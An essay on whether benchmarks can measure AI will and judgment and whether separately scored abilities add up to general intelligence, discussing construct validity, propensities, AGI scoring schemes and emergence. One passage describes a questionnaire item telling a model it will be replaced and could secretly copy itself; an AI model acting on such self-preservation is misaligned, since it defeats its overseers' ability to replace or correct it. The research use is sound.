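# Can Benchmarks Measure Will and Judgment, and Do Separately Tested Abilities Add Up to General Intelligence?

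## What a benchmark score measures, and what will and judgment mean

Most comparisons of AI systems rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks are meant to test one named ability, such as recall or arithmetic. Developers and commentators list the scores side by side or average them, and people often treat the result as a measure of general intelligence, which some recent definitions divide into ten such abilities. Critics object that will and judgment belong to a system as a whole, so testing each ability separately will miss them.

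Suppose an AI system passes tests of three abilities: memory (answering questions about long documents), planning (putting steps into a workable order), and reasoning (drawing conclusions from premises). A firm then puts it in charge of an office move. On Monday the system reads in a message from the landlord that the goods lift will be out of service until the 20th. On Thursday it draws up a complete schedule and books the removal van for the 18th. The system answers correctly if someone asks when the lift will be back, or gives it both dates and asks whether they conflict. All three test results were accurate, but the move fails because the system didn't use what it had read about the lift when it chose the date.

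One evaluator will blame the memory test, because its questions always specified which fact to recall, and will ask for a better one. Another will reply that no test of memory alone would have caught the mistake, because the fault lay in how the system used its abilities.

### From answers to a score

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) illustrates benchmark scoring with the task of giving the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 counts as an error of 0, any other answer counts as an error of 1, and the test score is the average error over all the items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the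 task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

Averaging throws information away. If a system improves by 0.20 on one item and gets worse by 0.20 on another, its mean stays put although neither item did. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, finds this pattern in published data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Over 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the average was under one percentage point, while the median of the average change per item was nearly seven. (The pairings share questions and related models, so they are one dataset and not 32 independent confirmations.)

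Even a sound average only records how some answers scored under some rule. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators often present such results as direct measurements of capability, when they are inferences that each depend on a theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

### Three inferences from a score

People commonly infer an underlying ability from a score, concluding that a system can reason because it solved the problems. They also infer that it will succeed at other tasks, such as problems in a different format or work in an office. Some inferences are about the system as a whole, as when the firm took three good results to mean that the system could manage removals competently.

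Inferring an ability from a test score is hard because several descriptions of the system fit the same answers. A system that does well on legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a text the tester supplies, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. Reynolds points out that these descriptions agree on every item in the test but lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for live research with current authorities. He takes the point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noticed that every emerald examined so far is "green" but also fits an invented word that covers green things examined before a certain date and blue things examined afterwards. Just as more emeralds of the same kind don't decide between the two words, more questions of the same kind may not decide between the descriptions of the system, so a tester has to vary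 the condition under suspicion.

A good argument for each inference still doesn't make a good argument for the chain. Reynolds writes this as

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences, "Warr" means that the evidence is sufficient for the use in hand, and the last term is the inference that runs $C_1$ and then $C_2$. One study may show that a model answers questions about supplied texts. Another may show that lawyers catch the errors in memos from a product built on the model. Both concern "legal tasks", but the first study ends at test answers and the second begins with memos, so nothing joins them. Reynolds also gives a real case of an untested step. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (confident inventions) because of how they had built them, and a later evaluation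 found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

This principle is about evidence and does not settle whether the abilities combine well. A system might manage the office move perfectly even though nobody had good grounds to expect it.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists met these problems long before AI researchers did. They use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give the example of a questionnaire about extraversion. People whose answers indicate extraversion must also tend to behave in an extraverted way, or the questionnaire measures something else.

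Researchers can't measure a property like this directly, as they can height, so they rely on indirect evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as its example. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should agree to some degree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). A test can also fail by leaving out part of what it is meant to measure. For example, a reasoning test of only number sequences would omit deduction and planning.

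What would count as success is itself in dispute. Freiesleben compares three accounts:

- On the causal account, the property must exist in the test-taker and differences in it must cause the differences in scores.
- On the nomological account, a property gets its meaning from its relations to other properties and to observable behaviour, and a test is valid if its scores show the relations that the theory predicts.
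- On the inferential account, what needs support is a particular interpretation and use of the scores.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for language models because the causal one requires claims about their inner attributes that are hard to defend. The choice matters for testing will, because a strict follower of the causal account will accept no test until someone has shown that the machine has a will that causes the score. A follower of the nomological account can instead start with a theory of how will should relate to other things and test that theory.

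A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance on something outside the test. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) mentions claims of doctor-level expertise based on good scores on multiple-choice medical exams, though exams are a small part of what doctors do. To check whether exam scores predict clinical performance, a researcher would need to measure both for several systems. Testing one system on many patients wouldn't be enough, because its exam score would be the same for all of them.

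The same score may also predict different things for people and machines. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that a machine with a given score on a human exam can't necessarily do what a person with that score can do. A score can also have one kind of validity without the other. It might reliably predict some outcome even though it mixes several abilities and measures none of them cleanly.

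### What the review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues examined how much the builders of language-model benchmarks consider construct validity. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered questions about the phenomenon being measured, the tasks, the scoring and the builders' claims.

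Nearly every article had a weakness. About 78% defined the phenomenon being measured, but about half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a small lead in the others may be due to chance. Just over half of the articles (53%) presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

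GSM8K is an example of such a weakness. The reviewers judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but its questions require reading comprehension and calculation as well as reasoning, and its builders didn't argue well enough that solving math problems demonstrates logical reasoning. Systems also do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

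In 61% of the articles, the builders described what they wanted to measure as a composite, such as "agentic capabilities" that include recognising what the user intends and producing structured output. Bean and colleagues advise builders to measure each component separately, which makes results easier to interpret. This is a sensible way to find a weak component, but it would not have helped the firm in the office move, because its system was not weak in any of the three components it tested.

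The review is better evidence of what benchmark builders report than of how good their tests are, since a benchmark may be valid even if nobody argued for its validity. It leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

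### Capability and propensity

The system in the office could spot the conflict between the dates, and did so as soon as someone asked, but it did not have the habit of looking. Researchers call the ability a capability and the habit a propensity.

A capability is what a system can do when it is asked and tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition, under which having a capability means that the system would reliably succeed if it "tried", and distinguishes having a capability from showing it on a given occasion. A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has several options. In an example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a model may know how to teach someone to make a bioweapon and still refrain.

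The two also behave differently in the mathematics of testing. A standard model gives the probability that a system succeeds on an item as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the item, $a$ says how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each item a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and multiply two such curves:

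$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

The probability is high between the limits and falls off on either side. The paper's example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars, which pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars on average. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of 500 dollars and an over-cautious one takes the certain 10, though either may be able to calculate these averages. In the paper's experiments on six families of language models that had been pushed towards one tendency or its opposite, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

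According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI requires providers to look for risks in a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as in its capabilities. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called the science of evaluating both "nascent".

### Two readings of will and two of judgment

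Will means setting ends and keeping one's abilities applied to them, though writers tend to mean one or the other. In the weaker sense, will is persistence towards a given goal. The firm supplies the goal, and the system shows will if it is still checking new messages against the schedule in the third week, when the work has become dull and other requests have piled up. In the stronger sense, which is closer to what philosophers often mean, will is choosing one's own ends. A system with this kind of will could ask whether the move is worth making, or take up an aim that nobody had given it.

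Some existing scales come close to both readings of will. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers test items for 28 propensities. Will is not among them, but conscientiousness and the discounting of delayed rewards relate loosely to persistence, and self-direction relates loosely to choosing ends, though the battery groups these traits differently. In every item, the correct option is the action that fits a stated objective. This suits the modest reading well. On the stronger reading, it also matters who stated the objective, because that reading concerns the choice of ends.

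Judgment is deciding what matters and what to do when no given rule settles it. On one reading, it is the ability to decide well under uncertainty. The choice between the three sums of money is a small example, in which the options and odds are given and a scorer can rank the answers. On the other reading, judgment is the ability to see what a situation requires before anyone has laid out the options.

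Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young constructed two inputs that differ in whether the model is told it has a decision to make. The first is a questionnaire item. It tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will do so. The second resembles what an AI agent would receive at work. It contains lunch plans, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival laboratory, and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. The agent would have to work out for itself that the email is relevant to anything it might do.

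Much of the dispute over testing depends on which meaning a writer has in mind. A researcher who reports that will is measurable may mean persistence, while a philosopher who replies that no benchmark could measure it may mean the choice of goals, so their claims may not conflict.

There are two questions here, and answering one doesn't answer the other. Can any test measure will and judgment, on either reading? And do scores on component abilities add up to a measure of the whole system, or does the whole have properties that don't appear in any list of scores, which some critics call emergent? Someone may think judgment is testable, but only in whole tasks, or that component scores add up well enough for everything except will.

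## The case for measuring intelligence part by part

Researchers who test intelligence in parts complain that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed meaning, so nobody can say how far a system is from it. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated it as an AI that can generate 100 billion dollars in profit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object that the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They instead define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as wide-ranging and skilled as that of a well-educated adult, and then divide that adult's abilities into pieces small enough to test. This lets researchers replace the argument over the term with questions they can answer, such as whether a system can repeat a grocery list the day after hearing it.

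Separate tests also help to locate a fault. When the system in the office move booked the van for the wrong day, the failure was obvious, but its developer would not know what to repair. The system might have lost the landlord's message, or kept it but planned badly. Tests of memory and planning can help the developer distinguish these faults, and if the system passes both, the developer has at least ruled out two explanations.

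Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about strengths that conceal gaps. A system can often finish a broad task by using something it does well in place of something it can't do. Anyone who judges it by such tasks alone will credit it with abilities it doesn't have, and will find out only when it faces a task where the substitute fails. A test of one narrow ability leaves less room for this kind of substitution.

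### Where the list of abilities comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities and is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis. Psychologists give a large group of people many different tests and measure how strongly scores on each pair of tests correlate. For example, people who know many words tend to know many facts, and people who can rotate a shape in their heads tend to be good at folding one, while the link between vocabulary and shape-folding is weaker. Factor analysis accounts for these clusters of correlated scores with a small number of underlying variables, or factors. Psychologists then name each factor after what its tests seem to have in common.

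The resulting map has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or associative memory. These group into broad abilities, such as reasoning or processing speed. People who do well in one broad ability also tend to do well in the others, and a single general factor at the top represents this overlap. Psychologists still dispute why the overlap exists. By the 2000s, publishers had revised almost all major individually administered intelligence tests along these lines, so AI researchers who adopt the theory can draw on many tests designed to measure one ability each.

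Hendrycks and colleagues call the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also refer readers to published criticism. The model is based on factor analysis, which finds abilities through differences between people, so a skill that all the test-takers had to the same degree would produce no correlations and no factor. The model may therefore omit things that nearly every adult can do, and an AI system may lack some of them. A factor also describes how scores vary across a population. It doesn't show that each person's mind has a separate part that produces the scores, let alone that a language model has one.

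### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues give a model up to ten points for each of ten broad abilities and add the points into an "AGI Score" out of 100. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
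| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about bags of pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
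| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe kinds of task rather than a fixed dataset, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They advise graders to rephrase questions in case the developer trained the model on similar ones. This makes the score harder to inflate, but two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

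Each ability's ten points are split among narrower abilities. For reasoning, induction gets four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what others believe) get two each, and planning and adaptation get one each. Planning therefore counts for one point in a hundred, which GPT-5 earns. The sample planning task is to fit visits to three European cities into 14 days, given which cities have direct flights and when a friend will be in one of them. This is fairly similar to scheduling an office move.

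GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to amnesia, because the system has to relearn the context in every interaction. The problem persisted after GPT-5. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind complained in February 2026 that developers' models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", and listed learning from experience among the remaining hurdles. He also described "jagged intelligence", in which a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could still get elementary questions wrong. In August 2026 the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model from 2025, and it is less clear how today's systems would score on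 the ten abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the workarounds that hide such gaps "capability contortions". One is to make up for missing long-term memory with a very long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A programmer can paste in an entire codebase, and the model will appear to know it. Another is to connect the model to a search tool so that it can look up facts it can't reliably recall. *A Definition of AGI* argues that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information, while a search tool retrieves facts without giving the model any memory of its own experience. Better engineering could overcome some of these limitations.

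### Google DeepMind's faculties and human baselines

Five months later, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out Google DeepMind's version in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They argue that earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. They draw on brain imaging, laboratory experiments, studies of patients and tests of individual differences. The patient studies help with abilities that all healthy adults share, because an injury that destroys such an ability shows that it existed.

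Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, self-restraint and other abilities that direct behaviour towards goals). They say that these faculties overlap and build on one another, and that a tester also needs to know how well a system can use several at once, so they add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition.

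They propose to test a system in three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, stay private so that developers can't train on them, and vary in difficulty and format. A third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
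3. For each faculty, evaluators calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues don't add up the percentages. They say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample, but this is true only for one faculty at a time. The half it beats at reasoning may not be the half it beats at social cognition, so a profile compares the system with ten separate rankings of people, not with any whole person.

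The two proposals also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the entire system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and people don't use the bare model. They acknowledge that if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events only measures how well it searches. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the same search a contortion, so a product with a good search tool could score high on memory under the first proposal and low under the second.

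Burnell and colleagues want every score to come with a measure of uncertainty, partly because an AI system can give very different results when it repeats a task. Google DeepMind later built a separate benchmark around repetition. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the benchmark has 544 prompts and checks whether models answer simple questions correctly every time.

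### Where will and judgment fall

The DeepMind taxonomy places will mainly under executive functions, in an entry for "goal setting and maintenance". That entry covers both readings of will, choosing an end and persisting in it. The taxonomy also places parts of persistence elsewhere, with sustained attention under attention, and remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop, under memory.

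The taxonomy has no separate entry for judgment, but it does include resolving conflicts between goals, noticing changes in the surroundings that call for a response, and solving everyday problems with common sense. Deciding what matters in a situation would draw on all of these.

Burnell and colleagues leave propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values, out of the taxonomy. They discuss them separately and call them a critical area of study for decisions about deployment. Will involves both faculty and propensity. The ability to set a sensible goal when a tester asks for one is a faculty, but whether a system sets one unprompted, and is still pursuing it three weeks later, depends largely on its propensities. The system in the office move might therefore score well on conflict resolution and still book the van for the 18th.

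The list of abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use has no entry for setting goals. The item closest to persistence, under long-term memory storage, requires a system to apply a user's rules and preferences "consistently and unprompted over time". The only ability with "judgment" in its name is musical judgment, for which a system might have to say which of two notes is higher.

Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a Google DeepMind competition on Kaggle, a platform for data scientists, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They chose these five faculties because existing tests leave the largest gaps there. The blogger zxsimon describes winning a prize in the executive functions track in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. GAUGE, a test by two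 researchers at a company in the Eros group, won one of the four grand prizes, according to an Eros Innovation press release, *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026).

GAUGE is directly relevant to the boundary between faculties and propensities. It measures how accurately a model assesses its own confidence, and then whether the model declines to answer when it is unsure. The researchers tried it on eight models with questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. A model can assess its confidence accurately and still answer when it is unsure, the same split as in the office move. The release describes the method but gives no scores, so it shows only that someone has designed such a test.

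### Necessary abilities and sufficient ones

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that complex tasks rarely use one ability in isolation. For example, following a film takes hearing, sight and working memory together. Their scoring shows how hard it is to keep the parts separate. GPT-5 handles long documents better than GPT-4, but the improvement raises its reading score, while both models get the same two points for textual working memory. GPT-4 can't process images or audio, so it loses points for speed as well as for vision and hearing.

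They also say that their equal weights are one choice among many and that their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. Burnell and colleagues add that testing faculties can't replace end-to-end evaluation, in which a system carries out a whole task from instruction to finished result. A firm that plans to use a system for removals should test it on removals. They see good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter in practice, since a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate this.

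These concessions weaken some conclusions more than others. If ordinary adult work requires an ability and a system lacks it, the system isn't as general as an adult, however good it is at everything else. That inference assumes the ability is necessary, which is plausible for long-term memory, although a good enough workaround could make even that doubtful. Concluding from ten high scores that a system has general intelligence assumes that the ten abilities are sufficient and that the system can use them together.

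Hendrycks and colleagues settle by definition whether separate abilities add up to general intelligence, since a score of 100% on their scale signifies AGI. Burnell and colleagues are more cautious, saying that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. The reason they give is that no human sample captures the full range of human ability, not that the faculties might fail to combine.

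### What an average does with a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, yet they calculate their overall score by adding up the parts, so a high total can hide a severe weakness. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage, even though its amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

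The choice of average makes a large difference for GPT-5. As percentages, its scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{90+100+100+70+40+0+40+40+60+30}{10} = 57.$$

To get the geometric mean, one multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

$$(90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 0 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30)^{1/10} = 0.$$

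The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes it zero. If OpenAI had raised the reasoning score from 70 to 100, the arithmetic mean would have risen to 60 and the geometric mean would have stayed at 0. If it had raised memory storage from 0 to 30 instead, the arithmetic mean would also have been 60, but the geometric mean would have risen to 54.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these two means as points on one scale. The scale runs from averages that let strengths make up for weaknesses to averages that don't. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the general formula is

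$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where a lower $p$ punishes weak scores more. At $p = 1$ it gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at $p = -1$ the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. With only two abilities, scored at 80 and 20, the four results are 50, 40, 32 and 20.

Fourati argues that none of these settings is satisfactory alone. The arithmetic mean can hide a total failure, while the strict settings reduce almost any uneven system to nearly nothing and so fail to register real progress. The coherence-based measure is therefore the average of $M_p$ over the range from $-1$ to $1$:

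$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp.$$

A system with 57 on every ability would get 57% on this measure too, because all the means agree when the scores are equal. The more uneven the profile, the further the result falls below the arithmetic mean. Fourati reports these figures:

| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27 | 58 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16 | 50 |
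| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence-based measure | 7 | 24 |

Fourati uses a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than in the table by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 rather than 0 because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. The published figures fit a replacement value of 0.0001%, but that choice is arbitrary and affects the results. If the replacement were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39 and its coherence-based score about 36%. That value would be no less reasonable, since Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of ten, which is too coarse to distinguish 0% from 1%. The 24% is therefore much less precise than it looks, though GPT-5 scores well below 57% on any version of the measure.

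### Whether a stricter average answers the objection

Fourati supports the lower figure by comparing it with scores on other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard collection of reasoning tasks, close to its lower figure of 7%. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two models and a benchmark score depends on how hard the builders made the questions. Fourati's data include two mathematics contests on which GPT-5.1 scored 94% and 1%, so one could find a test to support almost any figure.

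The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of average. Fourati also applies the measure to 17 published benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67%. None of these benchmarks checks whether a system can store new information over days, so a zero like the one that lowered GPT-5's score can't appear. Fourati grants that such a percentage can't represent progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

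Averages can also hide zeros within a single ability. GPT-5 scores 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech and two thirds for its own voice, but zeros for phonetics, rhythm and music. The geometric mean of those five scores would be close to zero. Anyone who objects to averaging away a zero among the ten abilities should presumably object to this too, and Fourati therefore regards even 24% as an upper bound.

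A more basic limitation is that the formula gives the same result whichever ability is weak. If GPT-5 had scored 60 for memory storage and 0 for auditory processing, every average in the table would be the same. But a deaf manager can run an office move, while one who forgot everything overnight could not. Unequal weights would help if we knew how much each ability depends on the others. Fourati suggests that future work base the weights on evidence of these dependencies.

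Weighting the scores would still not detect the fault in the office move. Suppose two systems have identical scores on all ten abilities, but only one takes the landlord's message into account before booking the van. Any formula that uses only those scores must give both systems the same result, however heavily it penalizes weakness. Fourati uses "coherence" to mean evenness, which shows whether a system has some of every ability but not whether the abilities work together. The stricter average makes it harder for strengths to hide gaps, but using it to judge the whole system still assumes that if every part is adequate, the whole will be too.

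Defenders of testing by parts can reply that unevenness is a useful warning sign, because a system with a severe gap will probably fail when a task needs the missing ability. Researchers could test this prediction by checking whether the coherence-based score predicts success on composite tasks better than the arithmetic mean does. They can also add tests of combined abilities to the list, as Burnell and colleagues did with problem solving and social cognition. A composite test might well catch the system that forgets the lift. That test would then provide the evidence about how the system's abilities work together, and the scores for the separate faculties would help to explain the result.

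## The case that whole systems have properties their parts do not show

Long before anyone tested language models, experimental psychologists had measured memory, perception and reasoning in careful experiments, but they couldn't fit the results together into an account of how a person behaves. Allen Newell, who worked on both psychology and AI at Carnegie Mellon University, made this complaint in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), a commentary on symposium papers he admired.

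Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had found and 24 either-or questions they were asking, such as whether people process information one item at a time or several at once. He doubted that another thirty years of such work, adding a hundred phenomena and forty questions, would produce a science of human behaviour, because the old questions never seemed to get settled.

### What piecemeal experiments leave out

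A person can do the same task in several ways, so Newell told experimenters to find out which method each person was using and to "never average over methods". If ten people each go from not knowing a foreign word to knowing it in a single trial, but each on a different trial, their average score climbs steadily from 0 to 100%. A psychologist who saw only the average would conclude that people learn gradually. A benchmark average can mislead in the same way when a model recalls some answers from its training data and works out the others.

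Newell thought the experiments also left out what he called the control structure, which he explained with the programming language Fortran. Nobody can tell what a program will do from a list of Fortran's basic operations, such as addition and the sine function, because the programmer also has to specify which operation comes next and under what conditions. Psychologists had good descriptions of some of the mind's operations, including an influential model of memory, but they made up a separate control structure for each task. In the office move, the missing step was consulting memory before choosing a date, which none of the three tests covered.

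Newell made three suggestions. Psychologists could build models complete enough to carry out the experimental task, which a flow diagram can't do. They could take one complex task, such as chess, and design all their studies to fit together into an account of it. Or they could write a single program that reads the instructions for many small tasks and does them all, or one that takes an entire intelligence test.

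One of his examples shows how component tests can help explain a whole task. Donald Dansereau wanted to predict how people do sums like 17 × 638 in their heads, so he wrote a program to simulate the process. The program needed half a dozen or more numbers, such as the time it takes to transfer something to or from memory. Dansereau could have adjusted these until the simulation matched people's times, but he measured each one in a separate small experiment. These experiments were useful because his program specified how the steps fitted together.

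Newell spent much of his later career on the idea of a single program, which he called Soar and presented as a unified theory of cognition. He worked on it until his death in 1992, according to the psychology blog Mind Hacks (2015). *This Could Be Important*, a memoir of AI research, describes how he and his students turned the theory into working programs and modified them to match what psychologists knew about human thinking. A language model also carries out instructions for a great many tasks. But Soar's designers wrote its control structure, while the developers of a language model train it and then have to investigate how it works.

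Newell's complaint was about explanation, so component tests can still be useful for other purposes. A buyer can compare how well two systems do arithmetic without a theory of the whole mind. Newell himself hoped psychologists would double their list of phenomena in the next ten years.

### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, set out four conditions that a property must meet if the whole is to be nothing more than the sum of its parts. If a property fails any of them, it depends on how the parts are organised, and Wimsatt calls it emergent. The load in a removal van has properties of both kinds:

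| Condition | Weight of the load | Whether the load fits in the van |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts, or swapping in equivalent ones, makes no difference | Met | Not met: the sofa may fit only if it goes in first |
| Changing the number of parts changes the amount but not the kind of result | Met | Not met: one more desk can turn a load that fits into one that doesn't |
| Taking the whole apart and reassembling it makes no difference | Met | Not met: a second crew may repack the same things and run out of room |
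| The parts neither help nor hinder one another | Met | Not met: an empty cupboard can hold boxes, while a fragile lamp wastes the space above it |

A score that adds up ten abilities behaves like the weight. Evaluators can list the abilities in any order, add further ones, or work out subtotals and combine them. If the total is

$$S = \sum_{i} w_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the score on an ability and $w_i$ is its weight, then one more point on that ability always adds $w_i$, whatever the other scores are.

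A system's performance on a long job probably doesn't work like this, and memory shows why. Let $m$ be the share of the relevant earlier information that the system brings to mind, and let $p$ be the quality of its planning when it has that information. If planning is useless without the information, then performance is

$$V = m \times p.$$

In a system with $m = 0.1$, improving planning from 0.5 to 0.8 raises $V$ from 0.05 to 0.08. In a system with $m = 0.9$, the same improvement raises $V$ from 0.45 to 0.72. The second increase is nine times as large, so no fixed weight for planning can be right for both systems.

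A module that stored long-term memories perfectly would have raised GPT-5's total from 57 to 67. On a job lasting several weeks, the module would also have made the system's planning and reasoning more useful. The total would not include this benefit unless the planning and reasoning tests required long-term memory.

Adding a memory module can also make a system's other abilities less useful. If the landlord writes again to say the lift repair will take until the 25th, a system that keeps retrieving the first message may confidently book the van for the 21st, when without the module it might have asked for the date.

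Wimsatt warns that people easily mistake a property for a mere sum, for instance when they extend what they found in some circumstances to others. Under the formula for $V$, for example, an evaluator who studied only systems with $m = 0.9$ would find that every extra point of planning added the same amount to performance. This would look like good evidence that planning has a fixed weight, but that weight would be wrong for a system with a poor memory. Wimsatt also points out that a property may meet the conditions for being a sum under one division of the system into parts and fail them under another.

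### Emergent does not mean unexplainable

Calling a property "emergent" can suggest that science will never explain it. Wimsatt observes that most philosophical accounts of emergence are incompatible with reduction (explaining a whole through its parts), while most scientists only mean that a property depends on how the parts are organised. Such a property can still be explained, as when an experienced mover explains exactly why the load doesn't fit. Philosophers call this "weak" emergence.

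According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that the behaviour of living beings isn't a simple sum of what their elements do. A stronger view is that even complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement wouldn't be enough to predict the whole.

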